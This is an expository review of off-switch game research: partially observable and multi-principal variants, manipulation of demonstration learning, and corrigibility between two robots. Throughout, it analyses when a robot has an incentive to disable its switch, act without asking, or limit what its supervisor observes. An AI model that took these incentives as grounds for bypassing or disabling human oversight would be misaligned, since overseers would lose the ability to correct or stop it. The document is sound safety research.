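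Russell also objects that the AI in the argument is certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero. He adds that a slightly wrong utility function needn't be a disaster, because if maximising it gives people 99.9 per cent of what the right one would, they are probably far better off than they would be by their own efforts. But this measures the error by its consequences, and a function that agrees with human values in nearly every familiar situation may still have its maximum in an unfamiliar one where it conflicts with them.

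Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring well before it is certain, when the benefit of more evidence no longer justifies gathering it. He expects that any learning rule people can now write down would by then have settled on values far from human ones. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people want, but even that AI would not let them switch it off. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts this last point but does not see it as a problem, since such a system would be "aligned but not corrigible".

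According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is over whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The running example shows why this matters. Suppose the robot has a test for whether its action is good. The test costs 0.5, and the robot believes it is perfect. The robot expects 7.5 from using the test and 6.8 from asking a human who errs 10 per cent of the time, so it uses the test. If the test is as good as the robot believes, the human gains 0.7 from not being asked. If the test misses half of the bad actions, the true average result is 5.5. If it misses all of them, the result is 3.5, which is less than the robot would have achieved by acting at once. The robot makes the same choice in all three cases because it relies on its own estimate of how good the test is.

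## A human who does not know what the robot knows

A supervisor can reason perfectly and still give the wrong answer if the robot has seen something that she hasn't. In the basic game this can't happen, because she knows exactly what the action is worth to her. In the third complication that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed, she lacks this knowledge and is uncertain about the robot's plans. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a robot can then have reason to bypass a perfectly rational human, even though the two share a payoff. The shorter version published at the AAAI conference in 2025 refers readers to the preprint for the proofs.

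### Private information on both sides

The game begins with a state S, which covers every fact that affects the outcome, including the human's preferences. The players may not know all of it. The robot and the human each receive a private observation, whose probability depends on the state, and then have the same moves as in the basic game. Both receive the payoff u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't.

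In the examples below u_o is always 0. Asking is free, and both players know the rules and the probabilities.

A policy is a rule that gives a player's move for each observation. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal pair of policies, the one with the highest expected payoff. They have to consider the two policies together, because the human's best answer depends on when the robot asks, and the robot's best move depends on how she would answer.

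### The File Deletion Game

In the paper's main example, a human wants to delete some files with a robot's help. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the robot can tell which. Running the code has these payoffs:

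| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose the robot always defers. On version 1.0, the human expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from allowing the code to run, so she stops it. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The code then runs only on version 2.0, and the average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

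The robot can do better by running legacy code at once and deferring only on modern code. The human keeps the same rule, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The table compares the robot's options when the human gives her best reply to each. (Apart from the values 1 and 7/4, the figures are new calculations, as are others below without a named source.)

| Legacy code | Modern code | Average payoff |
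|---|---|---|
| Defer | Defer | 1 |
| Act at once | Defer | 1.75 |
| Switch off | Defer | 1.25 |
| Defer | Act at once or switch off | 0.75 |
| Act at once | Act at once or switch off | 0.5 |

The human reasons correctly, and the robot's only goal is to maximize her payoff. But if the robot always defers, she is wrong about legacy code every time. She stops the robot on version 1.0, where the code would work, and allows it to act on version 2.0, where the code fails. Her error rate ε is 1 for legacy code and 0 for modern code. When the robot sees legacy code, the expected payoff is −0.5 from deferring and 1 from acting, so Δ = −1.5. With modern code, it is 2.5 from deferring and 0 from acting, so Δ = 2.5.

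The theorem about rational humans fails in this game because neither player knows U. The human knows half of what determines U, and the robot knows the other half.

### When one player knows everything the other knows

An observation is redundant if it adds nothing about the state to what the other player has already observed. Garber and colleagues prove that if the robot's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always defers, and if the human's are redundant, there is one in which the robot never defers. The better-informed player can work out any decision that the other's information would support, so leaving the choice to that player loses nothing.

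The first half of this result covers the original off-switch game, where the robot knows nothing that the human doesn't. It also extends the original result to a human who is herself uncertain about the outcome, as long as the robot has no information that would help her.

The second half is less comforting because a robot that knew everything the human observed, including her own preferences, would not need her decision, however rational she was. This is a one-round version of the problem of fully updated deference.

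In the File Deletion Game, the average payoff could be 2 if either player had full information. A human who could also read the code would run it only when it worked, and the robot could always defer to her. A robot that could also read the version number would make the same choices without asking. Since the payoff is the same in both cases, payoff alone gives designers no reason to prefer the version in which the human decides.

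### A better-informed human can be asked less often

Between these extremes, extra information can't lower the payoff of the optimal pair. Garber and colleagues take this from a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, which extends the idea that free information never hurts to two players with a common payoff. One set of observations counts as more informative than another if adding noise to it would produce the other. The noise may depend on a shared random signal, but the noise added to one player's observations must not depend on what the other player has seen.

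That restriction matters because the players can do better with less information between them. Suppose each player sees one of two coin tosses, and the action is worth +2 if the tosses differ and −1 if they match. The best average payoff is 3/4. If instead the human learns only whether the tosses differ, and the robot sees nothing, the best average rises to 1, because the human has the one fact the decision requires.

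More information for the human doesn't always lead the robot to defer more, however. A variant of the File Deletion Game has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code does harm on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The robot defers on both types of code, and the average payoff is 1. (The appendix gives 2/3 at one point, but the table and the paper's own figure give 1.)

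If the human can see the full version number, she allows the code on version 1.1, because the gain of 3 from code B outweighs the loss of 2 from code A. Her decisions about code B are now perfect, and deferring on it is worth 2 on average. Her decisions about code A get worse, because she now allows it on version 1.1, where it does harm. Deferring on code A is worth only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for running it at once, so the robot runs it without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3. If the robot had to ask every time, the average would be 7/6, still higher than before she could see the full number.

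A robot can also defer less when it becomes *less* informed. In another example, a robot offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
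| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A robot that can tell all three cases apart defers when there are few or some bugs, and fixes the code at once when there are many. A novice accepts the robot's help and an expert refuses it. This gives the ideal result in every case, with an average payoff of 11/6.

Suppose the robot can no longer tell "some bugs" from "many bugs". An expert's refusal raises the payoff by 1 in the first case and lowers it by 2 in the second, so on balance the robot does better not to ask. It now defers only when there are few bugs, and the average payoff falls to 5/3. The chance that it asks falls from two thirds to one third. Designers who hid information from a robot to make it more dependent on its supervisor could therefore make it defer less often.

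Garber and colleagues explain both examples by the set of situations in which the action goes ahead. New information makes new sets possible, and the optimal pair uses whichever set has the highest payoff. In the operating-system example, the best new set contains everything except the combination worth −5, and the players can reach it only if the robot runs code A without asking. In the programmer example, the best new set requires the robot to ask more often.

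### Letting the players talk

In the File Deletion Game, the robot has a reason to bypass the human only because it cannot tell her which code it has. If it could send one of two messages before deferring, she would know everything she needs, and always deferring would yield a payoff of 2, which is better than the 7/4 it gets by running legacy code without asking.

Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the robot has at least as many messages as possible observations. If instead the human can report everything she sees, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot never defers. The model assumes that sending messages doesn't reduce the players' payoff and that both players know what the messages mean.

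A channel that is too narrow for a full report can reduce deference. In the example that shows this, the robot makes one of three observations, R1 to R3, and the human makes one of four, H1 to H4. R1 and R2 each have probability p, and the human's observations are equally likely. Each entry below is a payoff multiplied by the probability of the robot's observation, so the average payoff is the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by four.

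| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| H2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| H3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| H4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the robot can't send messages, it always defers. The human agrees only when she sees H4, and the average is 7.5. With two messages, the robot tells her whether it has seen R1 or R2, because she needs to answer these differently. It has no message left for R3, so it acts without asking, which is nearly as good as the ideal in that case. The average rises to 9.875. With three messages, the robot reports everything and again always defers, for an average of 10.375.

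The probability of deferring therefore goes from 1 to 2p and back to 1. Since p can be as small as one likes, a single extra message can turn a robot that always asks into one that almost never does. (In the printed example the 1.5 is a 1, and a robot with two messages can do equally well by always deferring. Any value between 1 and 2 removes the tie and gives the result that the paper claims.)

The last example gives the human a message instead. She sees a number from 1 to 4 and the robot sees a letter, with all twenty combinations equally likely:

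| Robot's letter | Human sees 1 | Human sees 2 | Human sees 3 | Human sees 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +10 | −30 | +10 | −30 |
| A | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| B | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| C | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| D | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

If she can tell the robot whether her number is in the lower or the upper half, the two can get the ideal result in every case, for an average of 1.3. For instance, when she reports a low number, the robot acts at once on A, defers on X and B, and switches itself off on C and D. Without the message, it defers only on X and switches itself off on everything else, for an average of 1.

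Taking away the human's message halves the chance that the robot defers, from 40 to 20 per cent, as the paper's proposition requires. But it also stops the robot from acting without asking her, which it does in 20 per cent of cases with the message. By the paper's definition, a robot defers less whether it acts more or switches itself off more, though only acting more is a safety worry. In this example, a designer who wanted to prevent unauthorised action would do better to leave the message out, although this would lower the average payoff by 0.3.

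### A human who draws no conclusion from being asked

When the robot follows the optimal policy in the File Deletion Game, the human can infer from its question that the code is modern, because the robot would have run legacy code without asking. Garber and colleagues therefore describe deferring as a form of implicit communication. It carries one bit of information, and the robot may defer less often to make that bit more useful.

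Real supervisors may not reason this way. Even deciding whether some pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game. The paper therefore also considers a human who decides only from her own observation and infers nothing from the robot's decision to ask. The results of the version-number and bug examples don't change, because her answers are the same either way. In both examples, the robot would avoid asking even without signalling, because it can predict when her answer will do more harm than good.

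For this kind of human, extra information can lower the payoff. In one example, the average payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she learns to distinguish two situations that she used to treat alike. The robot's action looks slightly harmful on average in one of them, so she starts to refuse it there, although the robot would have switched itself off in the harmful cases. A robot that could choose what she sees would have reason to show her less. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, discusses the off-switch result alongside this problem and identifies three separate factors that can lead an optimal assistant to interfere with a human's observations.

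Yunjin Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* shows how much harm can result when a supervisor ignores what a question implies. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will probably fall, so the grasp would be worth −840 on average to the operator. With a sound bracket, it would be worth +430. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100, and the robot knows she would approve anyway, so it goes ahead without asking.

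If the human and the robot both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, its question would be enough to make her stop it, however unlikely she had thought a hazard was. Without that understanding, she stops it only if her own estimate of the risk is above 430/1,270, or about 34 per cent.

The robot in this model can only ask or go ahead. In the off-switch game it could also switch itself off, which would prevent the accident without her having to interpret the question. It might still hesitate to switch off, because it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is an operator who would want the grasp even with a broken bracket. But it would go ahead only if such an operator valued the grasp at more than 840.

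When the same task comes up repeatedly, the operator learns from the results. In the warehouse example, one hazardous grasp is enough to make her intervene next time, since even the mildest outcome raises her estimate from 30 to about 46 per cent. The robot could also ask in the first round, knowing that she will ignore the question then but take it into account from the next round on. Tong proves that this beats never asking if the robot assigns a high enough probability to her minding the hazard. In the warehouse, asking early gains nothing over letting her watch, because the first grasp goes ahead either way and she learns enough from its outcome. Asking early is more useful when she can learn little from the outcomes.

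### Is avoiding shutdown a failure here?

In the File Deletion Game, the human is better off on average when the robot runs legacy code without asking. If the payoff captured everything she cared about, it would be odd to call this a malfunction. Garber and colleagues still give two reasons to worry about it. First, it helps to know when a robot has an incentive to avoid shutdown, whether or not avoiding it is bad. Second, the payoff may only be the function that comes closest to describing what she acts to maximise. Her full preferences may be too complex for any such function, so a robot that avoids shutdown to increase the payoff may be acting against them. They leave it to designers to weigh payoff against deference in each setting.

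The second reason is more substantial. In the example, always deferring lowers the average payoff by 0.75, or 1.5 for each time the robot would have bypassed her. If having a say is worth more than 1.5 to her each time and the payoff doesn't include it, she should prefer the robot that always asks. Adding a cost for disabling the switch would not make the robot always ask, because once the cost exceeded 1, the robot would switch itself off whenever it saw legacy code.

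The common payoff also rules out a robot that misunderstands what is at stake. Suppose that legacy code on version 2.0 deletes the wrong files, which is worth −20 to the human, but the robot still believes it is worth −1. The robot runs legacy code at once as before, and the true average is (3 − 20 + 5)/4 = −3. If it always deferred, the human would refuse on both versions and the average would be 0. From the outside, the mistaken robot looks the same as one that is right to act, because both calculate that running legacy code is best for her and do so without asking.

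Nayebi adapts this game and makes the robot always wait by rewarding waiting more than anything else. In the File Deletion Game, this would lower the average payoff from 7/4 to 1, unless the robot could also tell the human which code it had.

Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples are "natural", meaning that similar situations often arise in practice. In the File Deletion Game, at least, the same pair of policies stays optimal when the payoffs change slightly. The game needs only a robot and a supervisor who each know part of what matters, and a question that gives her too little information to answer it well.

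## A second human with access to the switch

The last of the four complications is a second human who can also reach the switch. She may share the first human's goals but make her own mistakes, want something different, or be someone who shouldn't control the robot at all. No published paper appears to analyse an off-switch game with two humans. In 2026, Agrawal and colleagues list games with several principals (the people on whose behalf a system acts) as future work and expect them to be harder than games with one. Figures below without a named source are therefore new calculations. Published results do cover two related problems, an assistant that learns from several people and two robots under one human.

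### Two people who want the same thing

Suppose two humans get the same utility from the robot's action, and each makes the wrong decision with probability 0.3, independently of the other. In the running example (+10 with probability 0.8, −20 with probability 0.2), deferring to one of them is worth 8 − 12 × 0.3 = 4.4, slightly more than the 4 from acting at once. The value of deferring to both depends on whether either human can stop the robot alone or both must agree to stop it.

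If either human alone can stop the robot, a good action goes ahead only when both allow it (49 per cent of the time), and a bad one only when both fail to stop it (9 per cent). Deferring is then worth 8 × 0.49 − 4 × 0.09 = 3.56, so the robot disables the switch. If the robot stops only when both humans press the switch, 91 per cent of good actions and 51 per cent of bad ones go ahead, and deferring is worth 5.24.

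| Who can stop the robot | Value of deferring | Value at ε = 0.3 | Highest ε at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 8 − 12ε | 4.4 | 0.33 |
| Either of two humans | 8 − 16ε + 4ε² | 3.56 | 0.27 |
| Two humans, if both press | 8 − 8ε − 4ε² | 5.24 | 0.41 |
| A majority of three humans | 8 − 36ε² + 24ε³ | 5.41 | 0.39 |

When either human can press the switch alone, the second changes the outcome only if she presses after the first has allowed the action. This happens when the first is right and the second wrong about a good action, or the first is wrong and the second right about a bad one. The probability is ε(1 − ε), or 0.21, whether the action is good or bad, so her extra vetoes are no better than random shutdowns in 21 per cent of cases, which lose 0.21 × E[U] = 0.84. When both must press, she instead cancels the first human's shutdown in 21 per cent of cases, which adds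 0.84.

A second human who can switch the robot off on their own therefore weakens its incentive to defer whenever E[U] is positive, which is exactly when it would otherwise act without asking. A robot that expected its action to do harm would value the extra veto, but its alternative to deferring would be to switch itself off.

The effect is similar for noisily rational humans, although their vetoes are not random. The limit on β in the running example falls from about 18.9 to 10.9 if either of two humans can press the switch, and rises to about 41 if both must press it. Even if each person errs only 10 per cent of the time, the robot bypasses a group of seven when any member can stop it alone, though it still defers to a group of six.

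The robot's preferred rule is not always the safest. Suppose the robot still assigns probability 0.8 to its action being good, but the true probability is 0.3.

| Who can stop the robot | True average if the robot defers | What the robot does | True average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human | −2.1 | Defers | −2.1 |
| Either of two humans | +0.2 | Acts at once | −11 |
| Two humans, if both press | −4.4 | Defers | −4.4 |

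Letting either human stop this robot would protect them best if it deferred, but it is also the only one of the three rules that makes the robot disable its switch. (A cost of just over 0.44 for disabling the switch would change its mind.)

Asking the second human only after the first has refused gives the same result as requiring both to press, but takes an average of 1.38 questions instead of 2. A robot that shares the humans' payoff has a reason not to keep asking until someone approves. After one refusal, the chance that the action is good has fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, and asking a second person is worth 2.2. After two refusals, the chance is 42 per cent and asking a third would be worth −0.5, so the robot switches itself off.

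All of this assumes that the two humans err independently. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the second human's effect shrinks from 0.84 to 0.84 × (1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, deferring is worth 3.98 if either human can press the switch and 4.82 if both must. At a correlation of 1, they behave like one person, and both values are 4.4. Two supervisors with the same training and the same dashboard may have a correlation close to 1.

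The value of deferring also depends on which errors the two humans share. Suppose a misleading description of a bad action fools either both humans or neither, while their wrongful vetoes remain independent. If either can press the switch, the value falls to 2.72, because the second human no longer catches anything the first misses but still adds wrongful vetoes. If both must press, it rises to 6.08, because whenever one sees the danger, the other does too. If they instead share wrongful vetoes and miss dangers independently, deferring is worth 5.24 when either can press and 3.56 when both must.

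### Two people who want different things

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the human in their game could, at the extreme, stand for the whole human race. But this gives humanity a single utility function, which even two people rarely share. Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that tries to maximise their average utility. The robot is considering an action whose value to each of them depends on which of two equally likely states holds. Ann and Ben know the state, but the robot doesn't.

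| | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| State 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

If Ann alone holds the switch, she stops the robot in state 1 and lets it act in state 2. Deferring to her is worth half of 1.5, or 0.75, while acting at once is worth 1.5. So the robot disables the switch, even though Ann is perfectly rational and the robot doesn't know what she wants.

These are the two conditions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give for deferring, but Ann no longer presses the switch exactly when pressing it serves the robot's objective. In state 1, she avoids a loss of 1 and deprives Ben of a gain of 4. The robot is also sure that their average payoff is 1.5 in every state, so from its point of view every shutdown is a mistake.

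Ann and Ben needn't agree completely for the robot to defer to Ann. Suppose the robot's beliefs about their utilities follow normal distributions with the same positive mean and the same standard deviation, and let r be the correlation between the two. If m is the mean divided by the standard deviation, deferring to a rational Ann is at least as good as acting when

m × Φ(−m) / φ(m) ≤ (1 + r) / 2

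where φ and Φ are the height of the standard bell curve and the area to the left of a point, as before. The left-hand side rises from 0 towards 1 as m grows.

| Correlation between Ann's and Ben's utilities | Highest mean at which the robot defers to Ann |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 standard deviations |
| 0.5 | 1.37 standard deviations |
| 0.9 | 4.15 standard deviations |
| 1 | No limit |

The original guarantee, that a robot defers to a rational human however confident it is, holds only at a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 0.9, nearly every robot still defers. The only exceptions are robots whose mean is more than four standard deviations above zero, which have almost no doubt that the action is good for Ann.

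With one rational human, deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching off. Giving Ben a switch as well preserves only one of these guarantees, and which one depends on whether both humans must press to stop the robot. If both must press, every shutdown prevents an action that would have hurt both of them, so deferring is never worse than acting at once, however much their interests differ. But it can be worse than switching off, because an action worth −5 to Ann and 1 to Ben goes ahead. If either can stop the robot alone, only actions that hurt neither of them go ahead, so deferring is never worse than switching off. But it can be worse than acting at once, as in the example, where Ann still stops the robot in state 1.

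The robot could also keep competing utilities separate instead of averaging them. Benavoli and colleagues study this approach with a switch-holder who has several utilities. Their robot counts one move as better than another only if it is better across the utilities, without letting a gain on one offset a loss on another. They prove that no move is better than deferring in this sense if the switch-holder is rational, but that some move is always better than deferring if she makes mistakes and the robot is certain of her utilities.

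In the example, acting is worth 0.5 to Ann and 2.5 to Ben, while deferring to Ann is worth 1 to her and 0.5 to him. Neither option is better for both people, so the theorem leaves the robot undecided. Benavoli and colleagues expect robots that must weigh several utilities to defer more often, since several utilities are harder to estimate than one. Designers could tell the robot to defer whenever it is undecided, but whoever holds the switch would then get their way in every such conflict.

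### Learning what several people want

Another approach is to ask Ann and Ben what the action is worth to them and let the robot average their answers. In state 1, Ann then has a reason to report −5 instead of −1. If Ben honestly reports 4, the average is −0.5, so the robot stays off and Ann avoids her loss.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a more general version of this problem. One robot assists any number of humans, each with a private reward function, and tries to maximise a combination of their rewards, such as the sum. It learns what they want by watching them perform a task. Each human cares only about her own reward, so the players don't all share the same payoff as they do in the off-switch game.

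They call a mechanism (a rule that turns demonstrations into robot behaviour) straightforward if every human has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. Using a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, they show that few mechanisms are straightforward when people care little about the demonstrations themselves. A straightforward mechanism that doesn't use chance must either restrict the robot to two possible courses of action or let one person decide. Gibbard's 1978 theorem extends the result to mechanisms that use chance, which are straightforward only if they are lotteries over procedures of much the same two types.

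An off switch for a single action falls under the exception, because the robot either acts or doesn't. Neither Ann nor Ben can gain by pressing when they want the action to go ahead, or by holding back when they don't. But a press doesn't show how much is at stake. Ann presses whether she would lose 1 or 5, although the average is positive in the first case and negative in the second. So the robot can't tell from honest use of the switch whether acting would serve its objective. The exception also no longer applies once the robot has three or more actions to choose from.

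A revised version from December 2020, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows how easy manipulation can be. Many methods of learning from demonstration make the robot's behaviour match the average of what it has seen. A person who knows what the others will demonstrate can therefore choose a demonstration that moves the average to what she wants. If one housemate sets the heating to 18 degrees and the other wants 24, the second can set it to 30, and the robot will learn 24.

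For longer tasks, the same idea leads to a least-squares problem that a computer can solve quickly. The researchers tried it in a gridworld with two simulated humans. The second human did best by demonstrating honestly when their interests were similar, but did better by exaggerating when the first human wanted something quite different. In the December version, the researchers say that the method finds the best possible manipulation, while in the July version they call it approximate. They found nothing to suggest that the difficulty of computing the manipulation would protect a robot.

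Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme messages at no risk to themselves. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

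They turn this observation into what they call a collegial mechanism, in which people get a large enough share of their reward from their own demonstrations. If a human gives her own demonstration β times as much weight as the robot's later behaviour, exaggerating in it lowers the reward she gets from it. (This β is unrelated to the β that measures human error elsewhere.) They state that if rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, no mechanism can be manipulated once β exceeds M. They define M as the largest reward for a single step, but the argument seems to work only if M is the largest total for a whole run. Otherwise a person could give up one unit during her demonstration to gain many from the robot.

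Smaller weights also help. Take a vote among three people on three options, with ties broken at random, and suppose one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the others vote for her second and third choices, an honest vote creates a three-way tie worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice guarantees her 0.4, so she does that. Now suppose that voting means carrying out the option once herself, and that this counts as much as the final outcome. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the false vote 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. Across all possible values for the three options, the share that can tempt a voter to misreport falls from 1/3 to 1/9. (The July version puts the reduction at 1/9, but it is 2/9.)

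Honest demonstrations can still be uninformative. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person will demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that watches for a while and then settles on one option can learn everything it needs from a single rational person. With several people, its losses can grow in proportion to the time it runs.

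The proposed remedy is to let people take turns controlling the robot, which carries out each person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Since people prefer their rewards sooner, they choose options in order of preference, which reveals their full ranking. The robot then picks an option at random, favouring those with high rankings. With M options, the best possible total reward is at most √(M log M) times what the robot achieves on average, up to a constant factor. This guarantee is weak when M is large, and the robot has to carry out options that some people dislike to learn the rankings.

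Payments could solve Ann and Ben's problem more directly. The July version mentions auction-like schemes that charge each person for the effect of their choice on others, though Fickinger and colleagues don't use them in their own mechanisms. If Ann had to pay Ben what he lost when she pressed the switch, she would press only when her loss from the action exceeded his gain. She would allow the action in state 1, since losing 1 is better than paying 4. Her decision would again match the robot's objective, and the original theorem would apply. But somebody would have to know what the action was worth to Ben, who would have a reason to overstate it. A charge for using an off switch could also deter people in an emergency.

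### People who should not hold the switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a toddler's reasoning is too limited for the child to be given an off switch in a self-driving car. They add that this argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Competence is different from authority. A burglar who switches off a security robot may be perfectly competent. He presses the switch when the robot's action is good for its owner and would let the robot act when the action is bad for her, so his error rate is 1 by her standards, and deferring to him in the running example is worth −4. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, prove a similar result for a robot that defends a computer network against an attacker. However uncertain the robot is, it never has a reason to consult a human who reliably picks the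 worse option for it. A passer-by who shouts that a robot is about to reverse over a bicycle has no more authority than the burglar, but the robot should still listen.

In the off-switch game, a robot therefore has a reason to defer to anyone whose decisions track its objective, whether or not that person has the right to give orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of autonomous systems based on language models, emphasises that right. It distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions, including malicious ones. Its possible principals include developers, deploying organisations, operators and users, and it regards the choice of whose interests come first as partly a matter of governance.

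Definitions of the shutdown problem also differ on who can shut the agent down. Soares and colleagues in 2015 described an agent that tolerates its programmers' attempts to turn it off. Thornley describes an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, but doesn't specify who. Thorstad requires only that an agent shut down on request "in circumstances *C*". Those circumstances could include who is asking, though this leaves open how the agent would know.

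Connecting everyone to the same switch can reduce the value of deferring. Suppose the owner errs 10 per cent of the time and a toddler presses at random. Deferring to the owner alone is worth 6.8, but deferring is worth only 3.4 if either of them can stop the robot, so the robot disables the switch for both. If both have to press, deferring is worth 5.4, because the toddler often fails to confirm a justified shutdown. With separate switches, the robot could disconnect the toddler's and leave the owner's alone. A lock that lets only the owner use her switch would reduce its value only from 6.8 to 6.66, even if it failed to recognise her one time in twenty.

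If the robot can't see who is at the switch, its decision depends on how likely that person is to be the owner. In the running example, it defers if the chance is at least 42 per cent when the only other possibility is the toddler, or at least 74 per cent when the only other possibility is the burglar. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that its action is good, these thresholds rise to 80 and 91 per cent.

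A robot that judges people's competence for itself could also count disagreement against them. Suppose it sees a 90 per cent chance that the person is the competent owner and a 10 per cent chance that it is the toddler when somebody presses the switch. If the robot was 80 per cent sure of its action, it lowers the chance that this was the owner to 82 per cent. If it was 99 per cent sure, the chance falls to 66 per cent. The inference is valid if the robot's confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot would dismiss the people trying to correct it.

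Designers could avoid this by deciding who may use the switch before the robot proposes anything, regardless of whether those people agree with the robot. A physical key or a list of authorised users would be enough. Fickinger and colleagues mention a method by Pablo Samuel Castro and others for learning from several demonstrators with different levels of expertise, but that method also requires those levels to be known.

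### Two robots under one human

Researchers have made more progress on the reverse problem, in which one human supervises two robots. In the model by Dable-Heath and colleagues, each robot can choose one of two actions or let the human choose for it, and neither knows for certain which game they are playing. If the robots can't interfere with each other, they are more willing to defer to a more rational human, as one would expect. If they suspect that their interests might conflict, then under some conditions one of them becomes less willing to defer as the human becomes more rational. The researchers found this by computing examples and don't give a general explanation.

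Agrawal and colleagues stay closer to the original game. Both robots have the usual three moves and choose at the same time. If both wait, a noisily rational human decides whether to allow both actions, only one of them or neither. The true payoff is the same for everyone, but the robots may have different beliefs about it.

A robot is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other robot is off. The pair is corrigible as a group if two conditions hold. First, both robots waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing only its own move. Second, in every Nash equilibrium where neither robot chooses its move at random, waiting must be at least as good for each robot as any other move.

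If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, the pair is corrigible as a group exactly when each robot is individually corrigible. Whatever the second robot does adds the same amount to each of the first robot's three options, so it doesn't affect which one is best. This holds even though the human makes mistakes, because a noisily rational human choosing among the four combinations of two additive actions decides on each action as if the other didn't exist. The result holds for any beliefs and any number of robots.

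It can fail when the value of two actions together isn't the sum of their separate values. In the paper's main example, two robots each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split a budget 40/60, so the joint profit is 0.4 times campaign 1's profit plus 0.6 times campaign 2's. Each robot expects its own campaign to make 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's β is 1. Each pair in the table shows what robot 1 and robot 2 expect.

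| | Robot 2 acts | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Robot 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Robot 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Either robot would wait if the other were off, since waiting would give it 0.49 and acting 0.48. But when both are on, robot 1 does better by acting whether robot 2 acts or waits, and if robot 1 acts, robot 2 does better by acting too. So both launch their campaigns without asking, because if either waited, the manager might run only the other campaign. By their own estimates, they would do better if both waited, with 0.39 and 0.40 instead of −0.10 and 0.10. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, although the robots and the manager all receive the same true profit.

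Agrawal and colleagues explain such cases with a marginal-contribution principle. If robot 2 is going to act, robot 1 should consider only what its own action would add:

z = (value of both actions) − (value of robot 2's action alone)

Robot 1 waits exactly when a single robot with the same beliefs about an action worth z would wait. In the advertising example, z for robot 1 is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' profits. If its beliefs about the two campaigns are independent, z has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The threshold for normal beliefs, σ²/(2β), is 0.16, which is below the mean, so robot 1 acts. For robot 2, the mean is 0.576 and the threshold is 0.36, so it also acts. Because the robots disagree about the campaigns, each is more confident that its own launch helps, and the shared budget reduces the uncertainty that would have made it wait.

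By this principle, the failure also depends on how prone the manager is to mistakes. If her β were below about 0.42, each robot would wait even if it expected the other to act. A perfectly rational manager would always choose the best combination still open to her, so waiting would be at least as good as the alternatives for any beliefs and any way of combining the two values.

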